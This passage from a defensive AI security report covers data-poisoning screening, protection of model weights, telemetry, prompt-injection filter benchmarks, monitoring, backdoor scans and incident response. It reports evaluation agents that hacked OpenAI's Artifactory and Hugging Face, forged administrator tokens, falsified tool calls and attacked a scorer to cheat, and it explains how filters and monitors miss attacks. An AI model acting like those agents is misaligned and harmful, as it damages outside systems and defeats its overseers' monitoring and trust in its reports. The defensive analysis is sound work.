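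Imperfect screening can still help. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant about 2,500 to get 250 through, and a filter that removes 99% raises this to 25,000. In practice, the attacker's documents may resemble one another, so a filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. RAND's guide also recommends watching for anomalies in the training loss, a measure of the model's errors during training. This may reveal crude poisoning, but 250 documents among hundreds of millions would probably barely affect the loss. If both methods miss the poisoning, the defender has to detect the backdoor in the finished model.

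### RAND's five security levels

Once a model is valuable, the developer also has to protect it from theft. RAND (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each level should be able to stop, and gives benchmark controls for each. A laboratory has to meet every lower level before claiming a higher one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | basic security |
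| SL2 | professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | industry best practice everywhere, few copies of the weights, outside security tests |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | isolated storage, limits on outbound data built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
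| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely separate network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

At SL3, the laboratory has to treat its own staff as possible attackers, because an employee may be dishonest or someone may have stolen their account. Researchers can still run experiments on the model, but only through software that returns results and prevents bulk copying of the weights.

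At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone for the most critical protections. One example is a hardware limit on outbound data. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and at 100 kilobytes per second, copying one terabyte takes almost four months, even if an attacker fully controls the software. The same limit allows about 17,000 words of English a second, which is enough for a research team but not for a chatbot with millions of users. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about whether such limits work and what they cost.

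They did agree on the value of confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, so an attacker who controls the rest of the server can't simply read the weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology promising but not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. For example, the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips partly depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs assume the attacker can't physically tamper with the hardware.

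The benchmarks are based on interviews with 32 experts, not on measured break-ins. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top levels, so the benchmarks for the lower levels are more reliable. Some experts thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Which level have the laboratories reached?

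Laboratories seldom state their security level outright. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, places the leading companies broadly at SL3, with some controls nearer SL4. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company allows only approved programs to run and limits outbound data, but it enforces that limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

Earlier assessments were lower. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above it. Anthropic described itself as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but the post objects that the company had narrowed its standard just before it had to meet it.

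SL3 is a reasonable estimate for 2026, but it relies heavily on what the companies choose to disclose, and recent lapses are a reason for caution. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The incident suggests weak control over who could use the model, and SL3 depends on controlling access. It doesn't show that the weights were exposed, because people can use a model without having access to its weights.

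No laboratory is likely to reach SL5 soon. RAND considered it impossible in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues want to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. Their first draft focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing shielded buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs.

Even SL5 would leave other secrets to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to the methods and know-how behind a model. Someone can pass on a useful idea in a short conversation, so a limit on outbound data does little to protect it.

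The recruiting firm needs much less than this. Its base model is public, so a thief would gain only what the fine-tuning added. But the fine-tuned weights may contain memorised details of past applicants, so the firm should protect them at least as carefully as the CVs.

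## How are attacks on AI systems detected?

Some attacks will get past the defences described so far. To notice them, the firm with the recruiting tool needs records of what the tool did and a way to pick out the few that matter.

### What to record

An ordinary web log doesn't show that a CV contained hidden text or that the model then called an email function. Megas and colleagues therefore give logging a priority of 1 under Secure. They want logs to include the detection thresholds in force while the model ran. Without those thresholds, an investigator can't tell whether a filter missed an attack or someone had loosened the filter.

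OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for telemetry. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models, searches of retrieval stores and uses of tools. A span records one operation's start time, end time and a set of named fields. When a recruiter opens a CV, the recruitment tool might produce spans for looking up the hiring policies, calling the model and sending an email. A shared identifier links these spans into a trace, so an analyst can follow the sequence from the CV to the email.

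| What to record | In the recruiting tool | Support in the generative AI conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | the instruction, the CV and the score | yes, but off by default |
| Retrieved documents | the hiring policies it looked up | identifiers and relevance scores |
| Tool calls | the email function, recipient and text | tool name; arguments and results are off by default |
| Identities | the recruiter, the agent and the credential | agent only |
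| Versions | the model, system prompt and agent | model and agent; prompt name but no prompt version |
| Filter verdicts | the filter's score and whether it blocked the CV | no dedicated field |

The table draws partly on OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of the available fields. A firm can store a filter's verdict in the general field for evaluation scores, but another may store it elsewhere. Nearly all the fields had the status "Development" when OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in 2026, so their names may still change.

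With its default settings, standard instrumentation records that a firm's AI tool called the email function, but not whom it emailed. Recording only a retrieved document's identifier is also not enough if an attacker can edit the document afterwards. The firm should store a hash of the text or a copy of the version that the model read.

### Privacy, and the route to central monitoring

OpenTelemetry does not record prompts and outputs by default because they are large and often sensitive. If a recruiting tool logged them, its logs would contain a second copy of every CV, including addresses and employment histories. More staff could read that copy, a thief could steal it, and the firm would have to find and delete it when the applicant's data was due to be erased.

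OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the text separately and put only a reference to it in the span. The firm can then let every analyst see that an email went out, but require a reason before anyone opens the CV behind it. It can also delete the text sooner than the rest of the record. Redacting names before storage helps too, but the redaction software has to keep invisible characters and hidden text, since these may be the attack.

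The records usually reach the security team through a collector, a program that receives spans from many applications, removes or masks some fields, and forwards the rest to the team's security information and event management system (SIEM). The SIEM stores logs from across the organisation and runs detection rules on them. An analyst can use it to match the tool's email call with the mail server's log and the recruiter's login. Megas and colleagues also recommend monitoring AI traffic separately from other network traffic, so that analysts can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event.

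Engineers who use traces to find slow or broken software often keep only a small sample of them. A firm that keeps 1% of its traces will probably have discarded the one that recorded a successful attack. OpenTelemetry allows software to send the text to separate storage whether or not it keeps the span, but someone has to switch this on.

### Input and output filters

A filter for prompt injection usually gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1. The deployer chooses a threshold and blocks or reports anything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

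*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 such filters, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, on the text that agents receive from their tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, to get harmless examples, then planted known injections in the same data and repeated the calls to get attacks. The false-alarm columns below use each filter's default threshold. The detection columns use the threshold at which the filter flags 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

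| Filter | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks with a false alarm | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

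PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password update. It appears to perform very well on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, because its developers trained it on other examples from BIPIA. Its training data also included most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and it caught those attacks no more often than ones it hadn't been trained on. Horizon-Labs trained its filter on text resembling tool outputs, which seems to have helped more than training on particular attacks.

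*From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports much worse results. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its methods caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks, and two versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% at their default thresholds. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu, because most of the attacks in that test came from BIPIA, on which he also found that Prompt Guard 2 did poorly. A firm choosing a filter should therefore replay its own tools' outputs through it, as Liu did. Liu also found that removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of detection at the default threshold.

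Liu's detection rates are upper limits, partly because he chose each threshold using the same harmless texts on which he then measured the filter. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the threshold is set on ordinary text and doesn't change when new kinds of attack arrive. Liu's attacks were also fixed, and the adaptive-attack study found that a persistent attacker could get past filters that stopped every fixed attack. The table's false-alarm rates are more reliable than its detection rates because they don't depend on the attacker.

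### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters against jailbreaks. Developers write a "constitution" describing what the filter should block, use it to generate training examples, and train a classifier on them. The published versions cover requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

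*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that needs less compute. A linear probe monitors every conversation by calculating a weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it writes. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

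People paid to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. A weakness counted as serious if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older filters had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The improvement is plausible but not certain, because at the old rate there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts, if attempts were independent. Experts outside the paid programme also broke an intermediate version completely, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

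### Monitoring what agents do

Behavioural monitoring checks an agent's actions rather than the text it reads. The simplest form is a rule about what should never happen, such as the recruiting tool emailing an address that isn't on an application form. A statistical monitor learns what is usual and flags departures from it. For example, it could flag an agent that normally reads two policies per CV and suddenly reads 400.

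These rules can catch an attack however it is worded, because the attacker still needs the agent to do something. They miss attacks that stay within the agent's normal behaviour. For example, a hidden instruction in a CV that raises the candidate's score from 6 to 9 leaves a trace that looks like any other. The firm might notice only by having another model or a person rescore a sample of CVs.

A language model can also read the whole record and look for signs of an attack. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested four such guard models on recordings of agents' work, some containing injected instructions. On web-browsing tasks, the best one flagged the right step in 69.3% of the malicious recordings with no false alarms. On τ-bench tasks, the best detection rate was only 20.8%. Two of the guards found nothing in the web recordings, apparently because the injected instructions also worked on them.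 Rules that read only tool names, recipients and counts don't have this weakness, so it makes sense to set them up before adding a guard model.

### Detecting model extraction

Someone who copies a model by collecting its answers may never send a suspicious request. Asking for a proof, a summary or a piece of code is ordinary use, so a filter that examines one request at a time won't flag it. Defenders therefore have to examine account activity over days or weeks. Possible signs of copying include a very high volume of requests, prompts built from one template, unusually even coverage of many subjects, and activity that continues at the same rate all night.

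An attacker can respond by spreading the work across many accounts. Collecting a million answers in 30 days takes about 33,000 requests a day through one account, but only 33 a day from each of 1,000 accounts, which many honest customers exceed. The provider then has to connect the accounts through something they share, such as a payment method, network address or prompt template. A university class working on the same assignment might share some of these too.

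There is much less public evidence on how well account-level detection of copying works than there is for filters. A provider can't easily measure its detection rate because it doesn't know how many copying operations it missed, and it has a reason to keep its signals secret. Until better figures appear, it is safer to assume that account-level detection makes copying harder but doesn't reliably reveal it.

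### Scanning models for backdoors

A backdoor scanner examines a finished model with no information about what the trigger is or whether one exists. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{15}$ three-token sequences, and testing 1,000 a second would take more than 30,000 years.

Scanners use the model's weights to narrow the search. Some calculate which small changes to the input push the model most strongly towards a suspected bad behaviour, and follow those changes to a possible trigger. Others look for inputs that produce unusual activations, or compare the model with an earlier copy that the defender trusts. The search is easier if the defender can specify the bad behaviour. Gibberish output is easy to recognise, but favouring candidates who mention a certain sailing club could pass for ordinary judgement. A clean scan therefore doesn't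 rule out a backdoor.

Firms still need to scan a model after screening its training data. In *Malice in Agentland*, the strictest guard model would have left 158 of 200 poisoned recordings in the τ-bench training data, and 100 were enough to make the attack work 97.1% of the time. If a model passes both checks, the firm's remaining protection is to monitor what the agent does once a trigger appears.

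### Why most alerts are false

As with the scanners for model files, most of a filter's alerts can be false simply because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A filter with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of requests that are attacks, the share of alerts that are real is

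$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 840 hours a day, or 105 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

Tests often hide this problem by including a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Attacks make up 88.2% of the data in *From Detection to Decision*, so a filter that flagged everything would be right 88.2% of the time. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) uses one attacked document for every nine clean ones to mirror deployment more closely, but attacks are still 1,000 times as common there as in this example.

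The next table shows the effect of changing how the service uses its filter. In the rows with two signals, the second signal has the same error rates as the first, and their errors are independent. In the narrower rows, the service checks only 20,000 requests in which an agent reads outside text and then tries to send an email. These include 80 of the 100 attacks.

| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that is real | Attacks missed |
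|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, all requests | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Same filter with 0.05% false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% | 10 |
| Alert if either of two signals fires | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Alert only if both signals fire | 81 | 100 | 45% | 19 |
| One filter, risky requests only | 72 | 199 | 27% | 28 |
| Both signals, risky requests only | 65 | 2 | 97% | 35 |

The last row would suit a small security team, but it misses more than a third of the attacks, so the limits on privileges described earlier are still needed. It also assumes that the two signals raise false alarms independently, which is optimistic. If the second signal repeated 20% of the first one's false alarms, running both on all requests and alerting only when both fired would leave about 2,000 false alerts, and only 4% of alerts would be real. Two classifiers that read the same text are likely to make some of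 the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well. A text filter and a rule about email recipients should have even fewer mistakes in common.

Narrowing a detector to one job also helps because it can learn what normal activity looks like in that job. *PVDetector* (2026) describes a detector for single-purpose agents and uses 100 harmless queries to set its threshold for at most 1% false alarms. That sample is too small for a busy service. Even if none of the 100 queries raised a false alarm, the true rate could be up to about 3%, by the rule of thumb from the testing section. Horizon-Labs' result of no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs still allows a rate of up to 0.9%, or 9,000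 false alerts per million outputs. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

Automatic blocking saves staff time, but its false alarms interrupt users. If an agent reads 20 tool outputs during a task and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, about 18% of tasks will hit a false alarm. False alarms can also hinder defenders. Siddik reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, commercial models' safety filters blocked requests to analyse the attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

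### What a deployer can't see

A deployer that uses a hosted model can record what it sends, what the model returns and what its own tools do. These records are enough for most behavioural rules and for filters such as Prompt Guard. The deployer can't access the model's activations or weights, so the provider has to run probes like Anthropic's, which need the activations, and most backdoor scans, which need the weights.

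The deployer also sees only its own traffic. If someone tries an injection on 500 companies that use the same model, each may record one odd request, while the provider could see the whole pattern. But the provider sees less of an attack's consequences. It may see the model ask to send an email, but it won't know that the recipient never applied for a job. Detecting some attacks therefore depends on the two sharing information.

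Other gaps depend on what the provider returns. If its filter stops a request, the deployer may receive only a refusal, with no score or reason. If the provider runs a tool itself, such as web search, the deployer may get the answer without the pages used to produce it. The model name in an OpenTelemetry span can come from the provider's reply, so it doesn't prove that the weights or hidden filters stayed the same. Replaying a fixed set of test prompts each day can reveal some changes, although random variation in the answers makes small ones hard to spot.

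Megas and colleagues give monitoring outside providers a priority of 1, yet they list no considerations specific to AI because, they say, the methods are the same as for other services. That seems right for uptime and billing, but it is less convincing for a service whose behaviour can change without any visible fault. A firm can ask in its contract for filter verdicts, notice of model changes and warnings about attacks on other customers.

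### Are there shareable detection rules?

Security teams share many of their ordinary detection rules in Sigma, an open format for describing suspicious patterns in logs. An analyst writes a short text file, and a converter turns it into a query for a particular SIEM. This works because computers of the same type log many events in much the same way, as every Windows computer does when a program starts.

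Rules for AI attacks have not reached that point, and the released ones tend to describe text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, starts from a public pack of 26 detectors, built mostly from regular expressions (patterns that match particular arrangements of characters). Anyone can install such a pack, and it will catch copied attacks with little effort. But an attacker can reword an instruction far more easily than they can write malware that avoids starting a program.

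A rule about behaviour would last longer. In simplified form, one for the recruiting tool might be:

```
title:     Hiring agent emails someone who has not applied
source:    agent tool calls
condition: tool is send_email
           and recipient is not in the applicant database
severity:  high
```

Another firm couldn't use this rule unchanged. Its email tool may have a different name, its logs may omit the recipient because tool arguments aren't logged by default, and its agent's job may include emailing strangers. Stable field names would solve part of the problem, and the fields for tool names and arguments are a good start. The rest depends on each agent's job, so shared rules will probably work best as templates that each firm completes.

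### What "AI detection and response" products collect

Vendors adapted the name "AI detection and response" from endpoint detection and response, software that records what programs do on each computer. What a product records depends largely on where the vendor installs it, and a buyer can't learn this from the name.

| Where it collects | What it can record | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
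| Browser extension | what staff type or upload to chatbots | agents running on servers |
| Gateway between application and model | prompts, outputs and the tool calls a model requests | whether the tool ran and what it changed |
| Library inside the application | retrieved documents, tool arguments and results | applications that nobody has connected |
| Software on the computer | programs started, files written, network connections | the text that led to them |

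TrueFoundry, for instance, sells a gateway that exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format. The company notes that OpenTelemetry can carry an evaluator's score but doesn't perform the evaluation, so another component has to detect hostile prompts. In many products that will be a classifier much like the ones Liu tested, and buyers should ask for its false-alarm rate on tool outputs.

The firm will learn more from a trial of the product than from its data sheet. It can put a harmless hidden instruction in a test CV, let a copy of the tool follow it, and try to reconstruct the event from the product's records alone. If the analyst can find the CV, the model's request, the email's recipient and the credential the agent used, the product collects enough to investigate a real attack. If the records show only a risk score, the firm still needs its own telemetry.

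## How is an AI security incident contained and investigated?

Suppose the rule from the last section raises an alert, and an analyst at the recruiting firm sees that the hiring agent has emailed someone who never applied for a job. The trace shows that the agent had just read a CV containing hidden text. The firm now has to judge how serious the incident is, limit the damage, save the evidence, find the cause and notify the people affected. Some of these tasks conflict. For example, the quickest way to stop the agent may erase the record of what it was doing.

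### Triage

Triage means deciding whether an alert is real and how urgently to act on it. An agent that behaves strangely may be following an attacker's instructions, making a mistake, or pursuing its task in a way nobody approved. The analyst can determine the cause later, because the first steps are the same in each case.

OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face includes a damaging triage decision. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to agents in ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. The agents were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The alert may have looked harmless because people expect agents in a hacking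 test to hack. But the agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and kept it until an outage led responders to discover the compromise on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings of this kind.

OpenAI has since changed its default. It now expects on-call teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its monitors is false. This rule only suits rare and serious alerts. The filter in the last section raises 9,999 false alerts a day, so a firm that applied the rule to it would never have its service running.

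### How much did the agent do?

The analyst next estimates how much of the agent's work is suspect. If the agent takes $r$ actions an hour, and the firm notices the attack after $t_d$ hours and stops the agent $t_c$ hours later, the number of actions to review is

$$N = r(t_d + t_c).$$

Suppose an agent performs 200 actions an hour. If the firm notices the incident after six hours and stops the agent two hours later, the firm has $200 \times 8 = 1{,}600$ actions to review. At three minutes each, that is 80 hours of work.

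Stopping the agent ten minutes after the alert would reduce the total to about 1,230. Noticing the agent after one hour instead of six, without a faster shutdown, would reduce the total to 600. Earlier detection helps more in this example, but it depends partly on the attacker, whereas a firm can rehearse a shutdown until it takes ten minutes. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) includes the time from detection to containment among five criteria for deploying AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply.

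Investigators have to count suspect actions from when the attacker first influenced the agent, which may be long before the strange email. If the attacker used a CV to plant a note in the agent's memory a week earlier, and the agent works day and night, another 33,600 actions are suspect.

The analyst can sensibly start with the actions the firm can't undo or an attacker could exploit later, such as emails sent, records changed and credentials read. The analyst then has to trace the consequences beyond the agent. A recruiter may have rejected someone because of a false score, and another agent may have copied the planted note.

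### Containment

Four measures are available for most agents, and each leaves something for the others to deal with.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | the current run | planted notes in memory, new sessions that read the same CV |
| Revoke credentials | anyone using the agent's keys, including a thief | new accounts or keys that the attacker has already created |
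| Disable a tool | one kind of action, in every session | the agent's other tools |
| Isolate a data source | further sessions reading the hostile text | sessions that have already read it |

For the recruiting tool, the best first step is probably to disable the email function. This takes effect in every session at once, prevents the harm that is hardest to undo, and keeps the hijacked session intact. The analyst can then pause and copy that session, revoke the agent's credentials, and move the CV and recent memory notes somewhere no agent will read them. Like approval checks, these controls have to be in ordinary software that the agent can't change.

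Credentials that can create other credentials need special care. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the store that anyone could read, and made themselves a new administrator token. To prevent this, OpenAI needed to replace the signing key so that Artifactory would reject any token made with the stolen one, because deleting the old administrator accounts would not have stopped the agents from making a new token.

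Responders can also define the problem too narrowly. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised copy of Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then brought a rebuilt copy online, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. OpenAI had treated the incident as a set of software flaws, but the agents could still reach the same service and had the same reasons to attack it. The incident response leaders did not yet know how significant the messages between agents were.

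The response on 20 July was much broader. In the first hours, responders shut down six pods (groups of containers) that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked the evaluation from running, cut off outbound network access and eventually removed Artifactory from that environment. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. An up-to-date list of which systems run which models would make such a search quicker.

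Some operators can't switch an AI system off. Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure has to keep running, often with old equipment and with models that a vendor controls. They recommend limiting the AI system's authority in advance and preparing a fallback that works without it. The recruiting firm's staff can read CVs themselves for a few days, but a grid operator would need to have practised its fallback.

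The firm also has to decide beforehand who may order a shutdown. Siddik recommends assigning responsibility for pausing, escalating and notifying before an evaluation starts, and a firm should do the same for a product. With a hosted model, the firm can stop its own requests, but only the provider can suspend the model or block the attacker's other accounts.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the break-in

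Hugging Face noticed the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts and detected the compromise from a combination of signals. The agents had uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server run their code, then stolen credentials and moved into other parts of the network over a weekend.

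| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | agents break in; the last reconstructed action is at 14:14 UTC on 13 July | has not yet connected its agents to the attack |
| 16 July | discloses the break-in, attacker unknown | |
| 17 July | | asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | confirms that its evidence matches OpenAI's | investigates a new alert, finds the connection |
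| 21 July | | announces that its models were involved |
| 27 July | publishes a technical timeline | |

The last reconstructed action came about 58 hours after the agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server. The agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face closed the entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

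The investigators were unusually lucky to recover some of the agents' own logs while stopping the attack. The logs were in an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over and were using as a base. The investigators matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) presents the result. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take a person 880 hours, and the agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face gave the work to language models and says they did in hours what would usually take days.

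Hugging Face had to run an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers because the commercial models' filters had blocked the attack commands. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

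Filters also interfered at first with an outside investigation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The interference ended when OpenAI gave the investigators access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity classifiers. Such approved access could solve the problem for other responders, but they would have to arrange it before an incident.

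The two companies found the connection by comparing technical details. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left with an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it recognised the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server from its own investigation. The companies might have found the connection sooner if they had exchanged such details when OpenAI first made contact on 17 July.

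### Which evidence to keep

Investigators need the telemetry described in the last section, so the firm should copy it before any automatic deletion. For the recruiting tool, it should also save:

- the paused session, with its files and running programs
- the agent's memory and the retrieval store as they were at the time
- the model's sampling settings
- logs from the email server and other systems the agent contacted

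Logs from the email server and similar systems are especially valuable because the agent can't easily alter them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts they examined contained deliberately falsified tool calls, in which the agent ran a different command from the one shown. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an investigator who relied only on a transcript could miss a more careful forgery.

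Evidence also becomes less reliable the longer the attacker has access. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the servers running it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the copy in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. The recruiting firm can reduce this risk by copying its evidence early to storage that the agent can't write to, and recording a hash of each file.

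Missing records are harder to notice than altered ones. To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing partly because resets had erased pieces of many transcripts. The recruiting firm could pick 100 emails from its mail server and check that each has a matching tool call in the trace. An email without one would mean either the trace is incomplete or someone is using the agent's credentials directly.

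### Finding the cause

Because a model's outputs vary between runs, replaying the saved input may not reproduce the attack. If the hidden instruction in the CV works on 2% of attempts, the analyst needs 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The agent's memory, a web page it read or the provider's model may also have changed since the attack.

Containing an incident can prevent investigators from rerunning the model involved. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the main model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. That was a reasonable precaution, but Wijk and colleagues could not then test how the model would have behaved under other conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.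 Investigators could run a sealed copy in a closed environment without putting the model back into service.

Reruns are most useful as a controlled experiment. Suppose the analyst gives the saved input to a copy of the tool 500 times with the hidden text and 500 times without it, using an email function that sends nothing. The tool tries to send the email ten times with the text and never without it. If the text made no difference, the chance that all ten attempts would occur in the runs with the text would be only about 1 in 1,000.

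Researchers have automated parts of this work. ContextCite, a 2024 method from MIT, removes different parts of a model's input and measures how the probability of its output changes. For one suspect passage $s$ in an input $x$, the basic comparison is

$$\log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid x \text{ without } s),$$

where $a$ is the action under investigation. A large positive value means that the passage made the action more likely. The method needs the model's probabilities, so it works best on models that the firm runs itself. RAGForensics, published in 2025, traces a wrong answer to poisoned documents in a retrieval store. Other tools, such as Transluce's Docent, search large collections of agent transcripts for patterns, and Anthropic has released software for tracing which internal features of certain open models contributed to an output. Researchers built these tools mainly for studying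 models, so an investigator should check their results against other evidence.

The same caution applies to language models that read the evidence. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, mostly on AI agents that analysed transcripts far too long for people to read. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. A second suggested that this description might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues still think they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

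Better evidence can also change the explanation of an incident. Hugging Face worked mainly from the agents' commands, and inferred that the agents wanted to steal the evaluation's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed their reason for attacking. OpenAI would also have had to fix the impossible tasks and discourage agents from cheating.

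An incident usually has several causes worth fixing. In the recruiting case, the hidden text triggered the attack, but the firm had also let a model that reads strangers' CVs send email to any address. Removing the CV ends this incident, and the limits on recipients described earlier also protect the firm against future ones.

### What the response guides provide

Four guides could help the firm prepare, although only one has steps that software can carry out.

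| Guide | What it covers | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-61r3 (2025) | incidents of every kind, arranged by the functions of the Cybersecurity Framework | advice |
| CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (2025) | sharing information about AI incidents with the US cybersecurity agency and its partners | checklists for sharing, no containment procedure |
| OWASP's GenAI Incident Response Guide (2025) | preparing for and handling incidents in generative AI applications | advice that staff have to turn into their own procedures |
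| CoSAI's AI Incident Response Framework (2025) | AI incidents such as prompt injection and poisoning | advice, plus playbooks in a machine-readable format |

NIST's guide deliberately leaves out detailed instructions because they change too quickly and differ too much between organisations. It helps a firm decide who does what, but it doesn't explain how to quarantine an agent's memory. CISA's playbook is useful once a firm has something to report. OWASP's guide is the easiest place for a small firm to start because it deals directly with language models and doesn't assume any automation.

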